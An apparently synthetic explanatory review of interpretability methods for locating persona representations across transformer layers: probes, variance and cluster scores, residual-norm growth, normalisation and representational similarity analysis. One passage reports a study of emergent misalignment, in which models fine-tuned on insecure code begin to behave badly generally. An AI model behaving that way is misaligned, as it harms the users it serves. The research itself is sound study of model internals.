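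The directions along which personas differ therefore seem to contain information about behaviour that generalises across settings. Part of the gain may come from fitting three weights instead of thousands, which reduces overfitting to one dataset. The main experiments all use layer 14, so they can't show whether that layer is better than its neighbours.

### What the shape of the curve can show

Suppose the probe for Ada scores between 98 and 99 per cent at every layer. This flat curve would appear whether one layer had written the information or many layers had kept refreshing it, so it can't show which layers are responsible. The same is true of the plateau for personality traits described earlier. The curve's highest point doesn't help either, because which of many nearly equal scores comes out highest is partly luck.

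Probe accuracy can stay level across layers that differ in other ways. Yu and colleagues' probes remained accurate into the last layers, but the effect of shifting activations along the directions the probes had learned depended strongly on depth. Shifts made 60 per cent of the way through the models changed the verdicts in the predicted direction in 33 of 50 combinations of model, task and feature, compared with nine at the final layer. Experiments that replace activations can also point to different layers than probes do.

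A curve that rises from chance is more useful, but it still has several possible explanations. A layer may have brought new information to the read-out position, enlarged a difference that was already there, or rearranged the activations so that a linear boundary can separate them. A later fall in accuracy doesn't prove that the model erased the identity, because other kinds of variation may have grown. Which layer looks strongest also depends on the statistic. In the nationality study, overall accuracy was highest at layer 18, but among the tokens with the strongest nationality signal, the gap between the average British and Chinese probe scores was larger at layer 10 (0.29) than at layer 18 (0.20).

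Some papers report the first layer at which accuracy passes a threshold, such as 80 or 90 per cent. That layer depends heavily on the number of training examples. For example, if two identities have activations of 4,096 numbers with the same random spread in every direction, and their means are three standard deviations apart, the best possible boundary would classify 93 per cent of new examples correctly. A researcher who estimates the two means and draws the boundary halfway between them would get about 68 per cent with 100 training examples of each identity, 86 per cent with 1,000 and 92 per cent with 10,000. With a threshold of 80 per cent, the researcher would therefore conclude that the identity is readable at this layer with 1,000 or 10,000 examples of each, but not with 100. Real activations don't spread evenly in all directions, so the exact figures will differ, but with more data,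 accuracy will generally pass the threshold at an earlier layer.

Regularisation can also change how probe accuracy varies with depth. A probe needs large weights to detect a small but consistent difference, and a strong penalty prevents them. This is likely to reduce accuracy most in early layers if the identity difference is still small there. The scale of the activations has a similar effect. If activations are ten times as large at layer 25 as at layer 5, the probe can produce the same scores at layer 25 with weights a tenth of the size and a penalty a hundred times smaller. Accuracy could then rise with depth even if the identities were equally distinct at both layers.

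Jackson and colleagues avoid this by rescaling every number in the activations to the same spread before training. Mahadik and Skapars use the same penalty setting without rescaling. Skipping this step matters little at a single layer but would make a curve across layers hard to interpret. The first layer where a probe passes a threshold is therefore worth reporting only if it stays roughly the same when the researcher doubles the training set and varies the penalty.

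## Variance and cluster separation

Researchers measure how large the differences between identities are by comparing the spread between identities with the spread within each one. Probe accuracy doesn't show the size of these differences. The claim that personas separate in the final third of the network comes from comparisons of spread.

### Spread between and within identities

Suppose a researcher records a model's activations as it answers the same 100 questions as Ada, as a pirate and as a judge. At a given layer, m(k) is the mean activation for identity k, and m is the mean of all 300 activations. The two variances are

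between-identity variance B = average over the identities of |m(k) − m|²

within-identity variance W = average over all activations of |h − m(k)|²

where h is an activation recorded under identity k, and |x|² is the sum of the squared numbers in x. Dividing B by W gives the variance ratio, which some papers call Fisher's ratio. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026), a study of models that make predictions from tables of data, computes it at every layer. It uses sums instead of averages, but the ratio is the same if every group has the same number of examples.

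W covers only the variation that the researcher samples. If every question is medical, Ada's activations will probably vary less than if some questions are about sailing, so the ratio will be higher even though the model hasn't changed. With a single prompt for each identity, W is zero and the ratio is undefined.

Small samples inflate the ratio because the means of a few noisy activations differ by chance. *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?* (2026) measured how strongly activations in BERT, an older and smaller language model, separated positive from negative film reviews. The ratio was 0.07 with 16 labelled examples and 0.01 with 256. If the two groups did not really differ, the ratio would average about 1 ÷ (N − 2), where N is the total number of examples. That is 0.07 for 16 examples and 0.004 for 256, so the ratio measured with 16 examples was probably almost all noise.

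### Which scores depend on scale

Several other scores use the same quantities. For example, suppose each activation is a single number, and the model's activations are 4 and 6 when it responds as Ada and 0 and 2 when it responds as the pirate. The means, or centroids, are 5 for Ada and 1 for the pirate.

| Measure | Formula | Value in the example | Value if all activations are 10 times as large |
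|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between centroids | distance between the two means | 4 | 40 |
| Between-identity variance | B | 4 | 400 |
| Within-identity variance | W | 1 | 100 |
| Variance ratio | B ÷ W | 4 | 4 |
| Calinski-Harabasz | (B ÷ W) × (N − K) ÷ (K − 1) | 8 | 8 |
| Silhouette | average of (b − a) ÷ the larger of a and b | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Davies-Bouldin | (s1 + s2) ÷ distance between centroids | 0.5 | 0.5 |

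The Calinski-Harabasz score adjusts the variance ratio for the number of activations, N, and the number of identities, K. If the identities really differ, recording twice as many activations roughly doubles the score, so scores can't be compared between studies of different sizes.

For the silhouette, a is an activation's average distance to the others with the same identity, and b is its average distance to the activations of the nearest other identity. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and values near zero mean the groups overlap. In the Davies-Bouldin score, s1 and s2 are the average distances of each group's activations from its own centroid, and lower scores mean better separation. With more than two groups, it pairs each group with the one it is least separated from and averages the results.

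The distance between centroids can therefore grow from layer to layer just because the activations get larger, as they tend to do with depth. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) corrects for this by dividing the distance by the typical spread within the groups. But according to the paper, the result isn't a reliable guide to how well a linear boundary could separate the groups, because a few numbers in the residual stream can account for most of the spread. Suppose each activation in the example gains a second number that is unrelated to identity and has a variance of 99. The variance ratio drops from 4 to 0.04, but a probe can give the second number a weight of zero and separate the groups as well as before.

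Separation relative to spread can peak before the final layers. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) grouped descriptions of situations by the emotion they involve. The variance ratio rose from 0.028 at the embedding to a maximum of 0.086 at layer 13, close to the layer that a linear probe selected. Even at the maximum, most of the variation was within emotions. The ratio also rose and fell in *Emotion2Skill* (2026), which chose to read emotions at layer 24 in Qwen3-8B and layer 26 in Qwen3-14B, roughly two-thirds of the way through. The paper attributes the fall to the last layers preparing the next-token prediction, which increases the spread within each emotion. These results are for emotions, and personas may behave differently.

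### Persona statements in three models

Cintas and colleagues used a public collection of statements that a language model had written from the viewpoint of people with particular traits or beliefs. They chose 14 sets: one for each of the Big Five personality traits, five for ethical positions such as utilitarianism and moral nihilism, and four for political views such as liberalism and opposition to immigration. Each set contained 300 statements that matched the persona and 300 that didn't, as labeled by a language model.

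The researchers ran the statements through Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Granite-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, each with 32 layers, and recorded the activation at the last token of every statement. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions, or components, along which a set of vectors varies most. They kept the leading components, which covered 66 to 90 per cent of the variance, and measured how far the matching statements lay from the non-matching ones. They calculated each group's centroid from its convex hull, the smallest convex shape containing all its points, so it may differ from the ordinary mean.

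In all three models, the centroids were furthest apart in layers 20–31. Most of the other scores were also best in the last layer of Llama 3. Cintas and colleagues conclude that personas differ strongly only in the final third of the layers. They number the layers from 0, which they call the input layer. If the input layer is the embedding, layer 31 is the output of the second-to-last transformer block.

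The scores for agreeableness show why the choice of measure matters:

| | Llama 3, layer 1 | Llama 3, layer 31 | Mistral, layer 1 | Mistral, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between centroids | 0.403 | 27.57 | 0.110 | 5.403 |
| Silhouette (higher is better) | 0.500 | 0.792 | 0.370 | 0.251 |
| Calinski-Harabasz (higher is better) | 340.6 | 3,264.5 | 176.5 | 164.1 |
| Davies-Bouldin (lower is better) | 0.731 | 0.326 | 0.690 | 1.743 |

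In Llama 3, the centroid distance grew 68-fold, but the silhouette, which ignores scale, was already 0.500 at layer 1. The Calinski-Harabasz score roughly indicates how much of the growth was real separation. It depends on the square of the distance relative to the spread and rose by a factor of 9.6, so the relative distance roughly tripled. The remaining factor of about 22 reflects larger activations overall.

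In Mistral, some measures of separation improved between layers 1 and 31 while others worsened. The centroid distance was larger at layer 31 for all 14 sets, but the silhouette and Davies-Bouldin scores were worse for all 14. The Calinski-Harabasz score improved for nine sets, worsened for four and stayed the same for one. For this model, the final-third conclusion therefore rests mainly on centroid distance, the only one of the four measures that grows with the size of the activations. The paper gives the other three scores for Mistral and Granite only at layers 1 and 31, so the best layers by those scores could be anywhere in between.

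Some of the Granite scores can't describe the groups that the paper defines. At layer 31, the centroid distance is about 16 to 19 for nine of the sets, but between 2,074 and 27,948 for the other five. A very low Davies-Bouldin score means that the activations in each group lie very close to their mean, which also makes the Calinski-Harabasz score high. For two groups of equal size, the Calinski-Harabasz score can't be much below 1 ÷ (Davies-Bouldin score)². Granite's Davies-Bouldin score for conservatism is 0.001, so its Calinski-Harabasz score should be above 400,000 even allowing for rounding, but the reported value is 8,423. The other four sets with large centroid distances have the same problem.

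These figures would make sense if one group contained a few statements with extreme activations and the other contained all the rest, as can happen when an algorithm forms the clusters. This is only a guess, since the paper describes scoring the labelled groups instead. If the same explanation applied to Llama 3, it would account for a silhouette of at least 0.5 at layer 1 for every set, even though the paper describes the two groups as overlapping considerably in the initial layer. The early separation in Llama 3 is therefore uncertain too, and checking it would require recomputing the scores.

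### Deep Scan on the last layer

After choosing the last layer of Llama 3, Cintas and colleagues looked for the positions in its 4,096-number activation vector that distinguished matching statements from non-matching ones. Their method, Deep Scan, starts from the values at each position for non-matching statements. For a new statement, it measures how unusual the value at each position is by the fraction of the non-matching values there that exceed it. It then searches for a group of statements and a group of positions that are jointly the most unusual, alternately holding one group fixed while improving the other.

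The method picked out matching statements well. Its precision, the share of selected statements that matched, ranged from 0.77 for deontology, the ethics of duties and rules, to almost 1 for openness. Its recall, the share of matching statements it found, ranged from 0.76 for neuroticism to almost 1 for agreeableness. The five ethical perspectives shared 719 of the 4,096 positions, the four political views shared 386, and the five personality traits shared 312. The researchers infer that the model represents political views more distinctly than ethical ones.

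Deep Scan provides little evidence about depth because the researchers didn't run it on any middle layer. They checked three personality traits at layer 1, where precision was 0.39 to 0.60 and recall was at most 0.25. This suggests that differences in individual numbers are much clearer in the last layer than in layer 1, but they might also be much clearer in layer 15.

### What the statements have in common

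The three models only read the statements, and nobody told them to adopt a persona. Therefore, even perfect cluster separation wouldn't show where a model represents the character it is playing.

Cluster separation may not show where the model represents the writer's character, because the matching and non-matching statements also differ in other ways. One matching statement for agreeableness is "Everyone should be treated with kindness, dignity and respect", and one non-matching statement is "I rudely insist on having things done my own way". A model that only tracked positive and negative sentiment could separate these. Other sets contain negation, as in a non-matching statement for openness that begins "I don't appreciate ideas" and a matching one for moral nihilism that begins "There is no objective standard". The model also predicts what comes next at the last token, so differences in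 the final layers may partly reflect how the text is likely to continue.

Deep Scan's other results suggest that subject matter accounts for some of the separation. It separated political, ethical and personality statements from one another with precision of at least 0.89. When it separated one persona from others on the same subject, using only matching statements, precision fell to between 0.42 and 0.63 for nine of the 14 personas. Cintas and colleagues conclude that a significant portion of what they find for each persona is information about its topic.

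Topic can affect neuron activity as much as personality does, even when the prompt asks for a persona. *Beyond Static Personas* compared the activity of personality-related neurons across situations. In a plot of that activity along its principal components, the largest distance between topics for a single trait was comparable to the distance between different traits.

A better test would score the same activations under several groupings. *LASA* (2026) does this with the silhouette, grouping first by language and then by meaning. A researcher could label each persona statement for sentiment, negation and topic, and compute the silhouette for each label at every layer. If sentiment scored as highly as persona in the last layers, the final-third result would be weak evidence about personas. The researcher could also balance the statements so that half of the agreeable ones are negative in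 tone or contain a negation.

Another option is to test the directions on a different type of text. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found directions for the Big Five traits using questionnaire items and tested them on single adjectives associated with high or low levels of each trait. The directions separated the adjectives best in the middle to late layers. Using single adjectives largely rules out negation and sentence topic as explanations for the separation, but not sentiment, since "kind" and "rude" differ in tone as well as in agreeableness.

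### How many directions personas vary along

PCA also shows how many directions identities vary along at a given layer. Each component has a variance λ, and the share of variance explained by the first few is the sum of their variances divided by the total.

Lu and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the role vectors from the middle layer of three models. They computed separate vectors for full and partial role-play, so the 275 roles produced between 377 and 463 vectors per model. Gemma 2 27B needed 4 components to explain 70 per cent of the variance, Qwen 3 32B needed 8, and Llama 3.3 70B needed 19. Each activation has thousands of dimensions, so most of the variation between roles lies in a small part of the available space. Beckmann and Butlin treat this as evidence that personas form a structured space instead of a collection of unrelated vectors.

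The number of components doesn't measure how large the differences between roles are. Lu and colleagues averaged each role's activations over many replies before running PCA, which removes most of the within-role variance. The number of components could be the same whether Ada and the pirate are far apart or very close compared with the variation in Ada's replies.

The researchers compared the persona components with ordinary variation in the assistant's activations, using 18,777 replies to questions from a public chat dataset. Depending on the model, the components accounted for 19.4 to 33.6 per cent of the variance in these activations. Some of that share may have causes other than changes of persona. For example, a medical question might shift the activations in the direction that separates Ada from the pirate, even if the assistant stays in character.

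The analysis does not identify a special layer either. Lu and colleagues used the middle layer by default, but the first component had a cosine similarity above 0.60 with the direction from the average role to the assistant at every layer of all three models. The number of components also depends on the list of roles. Adding 50 kinds of pirate, for example, would have put more of the variance along whatever direction distinguishes pirates.

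A difference between groups can also lie mostly along the leading components and still be small. In the BERT measurements with 256 film reviews, those components contained 58 per cent of the between-group variance, but the ratio of between-group to within-group variance was 0.01.

A second summary of the components avoids choosing a cut-off such as 70 per cent. It is the participation ratio:

PR = (sum of λ)² ÷ sum of λ²

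If four components have equal variance and the rest have none, PR is 4. If the four have variances of 97, 1, 1 and 1, PR is about 1.06, because nearly all the variation lies along one direction. Adding the same vector to every activation or multiplying every activation by the same number leaves PR unchanged.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, used this measure to study models that start to behave badly in general after training on a narrow set of harmful examples. They suspected that this training damages a model's ability to keep personas apart. They compared three versions of Qwen3-235B: the original, one fine-tuned on insecure code and one fine-tuned on secure code. They gave each version 1,000 persona descriptions in a fixed template and recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt after each of the 94 layers.

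Averaged over all the layers, PR changed by only 0.52 percentage points more in the insecure version than in the secure one. The difference was clearest at the final layer, where the insecure version's PR was 10.5 per cent below the original's, a drop about 7 points larger than the secure version's. Because shifts and rescaling don't affect PR, the drop can't be due to all the personas moving together towards a darker character, or to a uniform change in the size of the activations.

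The experiment used one training run for each kind of code, so some of the gap between the versions could be specific to those runs. With only one prompt per persona, it also counts differences in the wording of the descriptions as differences between personas. Training on insecure code changed the number of directions most at the final layer. But PR doesn't measure how far apart personas are, so the original model could still separate them most strongly at a different layer.

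## Why variance tends to rise with depth

Distances and variances usually grow from layer to layer because the activation vectors get longer. Almost any difference between two prompts grows with them, whether it concerns who the model is supposed to be or an unrelated detail such as the name of a ship. An increase with depth is therefore weak evidence that later layers represent an identity more distinctly.

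### How adding outputs lengthens the stream

The norm, or length, of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. When an attention part or MLP adds its output o to the residual stream h, the squared norm becomes

|h + o|² = |h|² + |o|² + 2 h · o

The last term is positive if the output points partly along the stream and negative if it points partly against it. If the two are unrelated, this term averages zero, so the squared norm grows by |o|² on average. According to *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026), addition favours a growing norm unless the outputs systematically oppose the stream.

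*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers* (Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest case, in which every output has length 1 and is independent of the others. The expected squared norm after L outputs is then L, so the norm is about √L. After 64 outputs the stream has a length of about 8, and one more output of length 1 hardly changes it. Franke and colleagues argue that later layers have to write longer outputs to stay influential, which makes the stream grow even faster.

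If each layer's output is 30 per cent as long as the stream and at right angles to it, the squared norm rises by 9 per cent per layer and the norm by 4.4 per cent, so the norm doubles about every 16 layers. Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026), in *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, derive this kind of exponential growth for layers without normalisation, but don't offer it as a quantitative prediction for trained models. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives slower, linear growth in variance for pre-normalised transformers. In this design, which is the usual one, each part of a layer takes a rescaled copy of the stream as input.

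The difference between two identities can grow in the same way. If a layer adds the same output under Ada's prompt and the pirate's, the distance between their activations doesn't change. The distance grows only if the outputs differ, which they usually do because the copy that the layer reads already contains the difference. Suppose the two activations differ by a tenth of their length, and the layer's outputs also differ by a tenth of theirs. If the outputs are unrelated to the stream, the difference stays at a tenth of the stream's length but grows in absolute terms.

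A growing distance therefore means that later layers are writing further differences, but they would probably do so even if the researcher changed only the name of the ship.

If every activation doubles in size, distances double and variances quadruple, but the silhouette stays the same because it is a ratio of distances. In the earlier example with one-number activations, Ada's activation at 4 is 2 away from her other activation and on average 3 away from the pirate's activations, so its silhouette is (3 − 2) ÷ 3 = 0.33. After doubling, the silhouette is (6 − 4) ÷ 6, which is also 0.33.

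### Growth in trained models

Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, found this growth across a range of models and prompts. In GPT-2 XL, the norm grew by about 4.5 per cent per layer, or roughly eightfold over its 48 layers. They favour the explanation that normalisation makes it hard for a layer to cancel an existing feature but easy to overshadow it with a slightly larger new one. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, confirmed the upward trend over 10 million tokens of text.

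The growth can be much larger. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, ran short stories through the 46-layer base version of Gemma 2 27B. The mean norm was about 940 after layer 0, 3,300 after layer 12, 19,400 after layer 31 and 42,900 after the last layer. With this 46-fold rise, the variance due to any difference that stayed the same size relative to the norm would rise about 2,000-fold. This makes the 68-fold rise in centroid distance that Cintas and colleagues found in Llama 3 less striking.

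The norm fell from 29,200 to 25,100 between layers 42 and 43, then rose by 71 per cent over the last two layers. By the formula above, the norm can fall only if a layer's output points partly against the stream, so layer 43 must cancel some of what earlier layers added. Hollowell attributes the drop to the model's final normalisation, but that step comes after the last layer and can't shorten the stream directly. The rise over the last two layers would nearly triple the variance of a difference that stayed the same size relative to the norm, which makes the last layer a particularly poor place to compare raw distances.

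How much variance grows with depth also depends on the architecture. *LayerRoPE* (2026) measured the variance of the residual stream after every layer in models of 368 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Variance grew in pre-normalised models, and grew more in models that also normalise each output before adding it to the stream. At 1.3 billion parameters, the paper's own design ended with 4 times the variance of the pre-normalised model and 14 times that of a design meant to damp growth. Differences in raw identity variance between two model families can therefore be due to their normalisation schemes.

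### Similar lengths within a layer

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) seems to contradict all this, because it reports that activations from different prompts have almost the same length. Across seven models, with 40 prompts each, the standard deviation of the norm was only 2.3 to 3.6 per cent of its mean. High-dimensional geometry predicts a similarly small ratio. For a vector of d independent, normally distributed numbers, it is about 1 ÷ √(2d), or 1.1 per cent when d is 4,096. The instruction-tuned Llama 8B in the study, which has vectors of that size, had a ratio of 3.2 per cent.

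The two findings are compatible because one concerns the spread of norms within a layer and the other concerns their growth across layers. For example, norms could lie between 97 and 103 at one layer and between 970 and 1,030 at a later one. They stay within about 3 per cent of the mean at both layers, but the mean is ten times as large at the second. Guda attributes the concentration partly to the normalisation at every layer, but in a pre-normalised model this rescales only the copy that the layer reads. The norm of the stream itself has no upper limit, as Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) note in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*. All of Guda's prompts called for a one-token answer, so more varied text might produce a wider spread.

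If Ada's and the pirate's activations have the same norm R, the distance between them depends only on R and the angle between them:

distance = 2R × sin(angle ÷ 2)

At a fixed angle of 20 degrees, the distance is 0.35R, so with Gemma's norms it would rise from about 330 after layer 0 to 14,900 after the last layer.

### Shared components and outlier coordinates

Activations at a layer often share a large component, whatever the prompt. The resulting unevenness of directions, called anisotropy, makes cosine similarities uniformly high. If Ada's activation is (100, 3) and the pirate's is (100, −3), their cosine similarity is 0.998, even though their second coordinates have opposite signs. Distances and variances aren't affected, because subtracting one activation from the other cancels the shared 100.

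Centring, or subtracting the mean activation, removes the shared component. The mean should come from a wide range of text, not just from the identities being compared. With only Ada and the pirate, centring on their own mean gives a cosine similarity of −1, however similar they are. With K identities, it gives an average pairwise similarity of −1 ÷ (K − 1) if the centred vectors are equally long. Lawson and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the mean over their whole dataset at each layer before comparing neighbouring layers. The survey-group study in the next section also centres its activations.

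A few coordinates of the activation vector can also take very large values. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online collection of interpretability research, counts a value as an outlier if its absolute size exceeds 6, and finds that the number of outliers grows through the model's layers. Because this threshold is fixed, rising norms alone would cause some of that growth. Ji and colleagues measured excess kurtosis, which describes how much of a distribution lies in its extremes and does not depend on scale. During training, their models with ordinary residual connections developed more extreme values than those without.

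An outlier coordinate whose value is the same for every input, say 1,000, adds a million to the squared norm but nothing to the variance. If the value is instead 900 for half the replies and 1,100 for the rest, it adds 10,000 to the variance, which can obscure the identity difference even if the coordinate is unrelated to identity. Guda, drawing on earlier work, says that the largest activations stay roughly constant across inputs and so contribute little variance. Researchers can check this for their own prompts by listing the coordinates with the greatest variance at each layer.

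### What each correction assumes

Researchers can correct for these effects in several ways, each of which depends on its own assumption.

| Correction | What it does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by the typical norm | Removes overall growth | The norm and the differences between prompts grow together |
| Apply the next block's normalisation | Gives the vector that the next attention part or MLP reads | What matters is the input to the next step |
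| Centring | Removes the shared component from cosine similarities | The mean comes from representative text |
| Whitening | Gives every direction the same variance | There is enough data to estimate the variance in every direction |
| Divide by within-identity variance | Measures separation relative to ordinary variation | The questions and templates cover that variation |
| Subtract the curve for unrelated prompt changes | Removes the effect of changing the prompt at all | The unrelated change is comparable in length and position |

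Dividing by the norm can overcorrect. Suppose a shared component grows from 10 to 100 while the distance between Ada and the pirate grows from 4 to 8. The distance divided by the norm then falls from about 0.4 to 0.08. But if the spread within each identity also doubles, the two identities are as easy to tell apart as before. A constant outlier coordinate can have the same effect.

Whitening handles directions that vary a lot for unrelated reasons better. In the earlier example, adding a second number with a variance of 99 reduced the variance ratio from 4 to 0.04. Whitening by the within-identity variance would shrink that number and leave the two means 4 standard deviations apart. But with activations of 4,096 numbers, the researcher has to estimate about 8.4 million variances and covariances. With fewer examples than dimensions, some directions show no variance, and the method would divide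 by zero. Whitening also magnifies directions in which activations barely vary, and the model may not use them.

Hollowell used a more limited correction, removing the directions in which activations varied most on 500 emotionally neutral dialogues. This removed 18 per cent of the variance in the emotion vectors. The same step could remove real persona information, because the directions that separate Lu and colleagues' roles also account for about a fifth to a third of the variance in ordinary assistant replies.

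Subtracting a control curve doesn't remove the effect of scale. If changing the identity moves the activations by 4 and changing the ship's name moves them by 3, the difference is 1. If all the activations grow tenfold, the difference becomes 10. Dividing the identity distance by the ship-name distance gives 1.33 in both cases, so a ratio is safer.

Normalising with the next block's own settings is the easiest to justify because it reproduces what the model computes. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of the activation's numbers, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each number by a learned gain and adds a learned shift. Vigneaux and colleagues tested how much normalisation affects probes that reconstruct the grammatical structure of sentences. A linear probe can learn to compensate for every step except the division, because the standard deviation differs from token to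 token. In GPT-2, the best probe recovered 77.6 per cent of grammatical links from raw activations and 77.4 per cent from normalised ones. The gap exceeded 1.5 percentage points only at the deepest recording points, where norms grow sharply.

Normalisation may similarly have little effect on identity probes, whose trained weights could compensate for the gains, but distances and variances have no such weights. In Gemma 2 27B, the gains of the final normalisation reach about 82, so a few coordinates could dominate any distance measured after it.

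Researchers also have to normalise each activation before subtracting. Normalising the persona vector itself would give small and large differences the same length before the gains apply, erasing the size they want to measure. Hollowell saw a related problem when converting emotion vectors into the words they promote. After the final normalisation, "guilt" dropped out of the top five words for the "guilty" vector, and the top words for "sad" filled up with word fragments.

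Even correctly normalised activations should change less from layer to layer as depth increases. *ResiDual* (2023) derives this for pre-normalised models with independent layer outputs, where the typical change at layer k is proportional to 1 ÷ √k, so the change at layer 16 would be half that at layer 4. If a normalised identity curve flattens in the later layers, the cause may therefore be the architecture more than anything about identity.

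### A share that falls while norms rise

Hollowell's emotion study shows how much a scale-free measure can differ from a raw one. The study used stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, covering 171 emotions. For each emotion and layer, Hollowell averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards and subtracted the average over all emotions. The resulting vectors grew longer almost continuously with depth and were longest at the last layer.

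The share of variance along the leading principal component instead peaked at 43.0 per cent at layer 10, fell to about 27 per cent across layers 27–34 and rose back to about 42 per cent at the last layer. Multiplying all the vectors by the same number leaves this share unchanged, so uniform growth can't explain this fall and rise.

If the emotion vectors grew in proportion to the residual stream between layers 12 and 31, the variance along the leading component rose at least twentyfold, even though the component's share of total variance is close to its lowest at layer 31. A plot of raw variance would then have shown this component growing steadily over layers where its share was falling.

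What the leading component represents also changes with depth. Its correlation with human ratings of each emotion's pleasantness averaged about 0.48 in layers 12–21 and 0.74 in layers 27–34, where its share of the variance was lowest. Similarly, a direction that dominates the differences between Ada, the pirate and the judge at one layer may reflect something other than their characters.

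## Correlating identities with outside profiles

Variance and cluster scores can show that a layer separates identities, but not whether it places Ada nearer a surgeon than a pirate. To check the arrangement, researchers compute a profile correlation, which correlates the distances between identities inside the model with distances from outside data, such as survey answers or personality ratings.

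### Comparing two sets of distances

Suppose a researcher has the mean activations at one layer for Ada, a surgeon, a pirate and a judge, and volunteers have rated the same four characters on a list of traits. Four identities make six pairs, and each pair has one distance in the activations and one in the ratings:

| Pair | Distance in the activations (rank) | Distance in the ratings (rank) |
|---|---|---|
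| Ada and surgeon | 0.1 (1) | 4 (1) |
| Surgeon and judge | 0.3 (2) | 18 (4) |
| Ada and judge | 0.4 (3) | 15 (3) |
| Pirate and judge | 0.5 (4) | 11 (2) |
| Ada and pirate | 0.6 (5) | 25 (5) |
| Surgeon and pirate | 0.7 (6) | 28 (6) |

Written out in full, each set of distances is a dissimilarity matrix, a square table with a row and a column for every identity. The diagonal contains only zeros and the lower half repeats the upper half, so the researcher needs only the upper triangle, which is the six numbers listed here. The Spearman correlation compares their ranks:

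correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) ÷ (n³ − n)

where n is the number of pairs. Two pairs differ by two ranks each, so the sum is 8 and the correlation is 1 − 48 ÷ 210, or 0.77. Repeating the calculation at every layer gives a curve over depth.

Neuroscientists call this procedure representational similarity analysis (RSA) and use it to compare brain recordings with computational models. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili et al., 2014) describes the matrix as a summary of which distinctions a system emphasises and which it plays down. The two sources don't need the same units or number of dimensions, because RSA compares only distances. If all the activations grow by the same factor, the ranks of those distances don't change.

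Testing whether a correlation could be due to chance takes more care, because the pairs aren't independent. Ada appears in three of the six pairs. With 30 identities, each appears in 29 of the 435 pairs, so one badly measured activation distorts 29 distances, which an ordinary significance test would treat as separate pieces of evidence.

The Mantel test avoids this by shuffling identities instead of pairs. The researcher keeps one matrix fixed, reassigns the identity labels of the other at random (moving each row together with its column), and recomputes the correlation thousands of times. *Computational mechanisms underlying cortical responses to the affordance properties of visual scenes*, a study of how the brain responds to scenes, uses the formula

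p = (number of shuffles with at least the observed correlation + 1) ÷ (number of shuffles + 1)

Four identities have only 24 possible orders, so the researcher can try them all. Swapping the labels of Ada and the surgeon also gives 0.77, and no other reordering reaches 0.77, so p is 2 ÷ 24, or 0.08. Even a perfect match could not bring p below 1 ÷ 24, or 0.04.

The test assumes that the labels would be interchangeable if the two matrices were unrelated. *Dismantling the Mantel tests* (2011) showed by simulation that the test does not keep to its intended false positive rate when the data are autocorrelated, meaning that neighbouring items resemble each other. Identities often come in related groups, such as successive age groups or several kinds of doctor, so their p-values may be too small. A small p-value also applies only to the identities in the matrix. According to *Statistical inference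 on representational geometries*, generalising to new items is difficult because each one adds a set of interdependent distances.

### Survey groups in Mistral-7B

The most detailed application to identities is *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026), a single-author preprint. It takes the outside distances from the American Trends Panel, a series of US opinion surveys run by the Pew Research Center. It covers 169 identity groups, each combining two attributes, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 30–49. The groups fall into six types, based on the kinds of attribute they combine.

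For each pair of groups, Robbani averaged the Wasserstein distance between their answers over up to 300 questions. The distance measures what share of one group's answers would have to move, and how far along the answer scale, to match the other group's. If a fifth of the answers had to move by one step, the distance would be 0.2.

Four templates presented each group to the version of Mistral-7B without chat training: a statement about a survey respondent, a first-person statement, a structured profile, and a question with its answer. Only the first-person template comes close to telling the model who it is, so the results mostly concern a person the model reads about.

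Robbani recorded activations at the last token of the prompt in 1,089 locations. These were the residual stream at 33 points (the embedding and the output of each of the 32 layers), the output of each of the 1,024 attention heads, and the 32 MLP outputs. Robbani defined the distance between two groups at a location as one minus the cosine similarity of their activations.

With all 169 groups in one matrix, the residual stream's correlation with the survey peaked at only about 0.17, at point 17 (the output of layer 16, counting from 0). Within some types of group, the correlation was much higher. It reached about 0.50 for groups defined by age and party and for those defined by education and income, but only 0.07 for those defined by race and religion. The single matrix also includes pairs of different types, such as Asian Hindus and young Democrats, whose prompts mention different attributes.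 For these pairs, distances in the model correlated negatively with distances in the survey, so Robbani compared groups only within a type.

Centring the activations illustrates the same problem. It raised the pooled correlation at point 17 from 0.19 to 0.30 but lowered the correlation within all three types that Robbani checked. The pooled correlation rose because centring put the types on a common scale, so the main results use uncentred activations.

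Attention heads matched the survey better than the residual stream did. The table gives results for activations averaged over the four templates, with layers counted from 0:

| Attributes | Residual stream, best point | Best head | Best head, held-out | Layer of best head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.59–0.63 | 11 |
| Education and income | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.58–0.63 | 14 |
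| Religion and party | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.50–0.52 | 11 |
| Race and party | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.41–0.52 | 23 |
| Race and ideology | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30–0.41 | 8 |
| Race and religion | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.21–0.32 | 28 |

The best of 1,024 heads will show a high correlation even if none of them contains relevant information. To account for this, Robbani shuffled the group labels repeatedly and picked the best head each time. In 5 per cent of shuffles, that head's correlation exceeded a threshold of between 0.34 and 0.46, depending on the type. With the real labels, the best head exceeded the threshold for all six types. The held-out column is the fairer estimate, because it comes from choosing a head on some of the templates or groups and scoring it on the rest.

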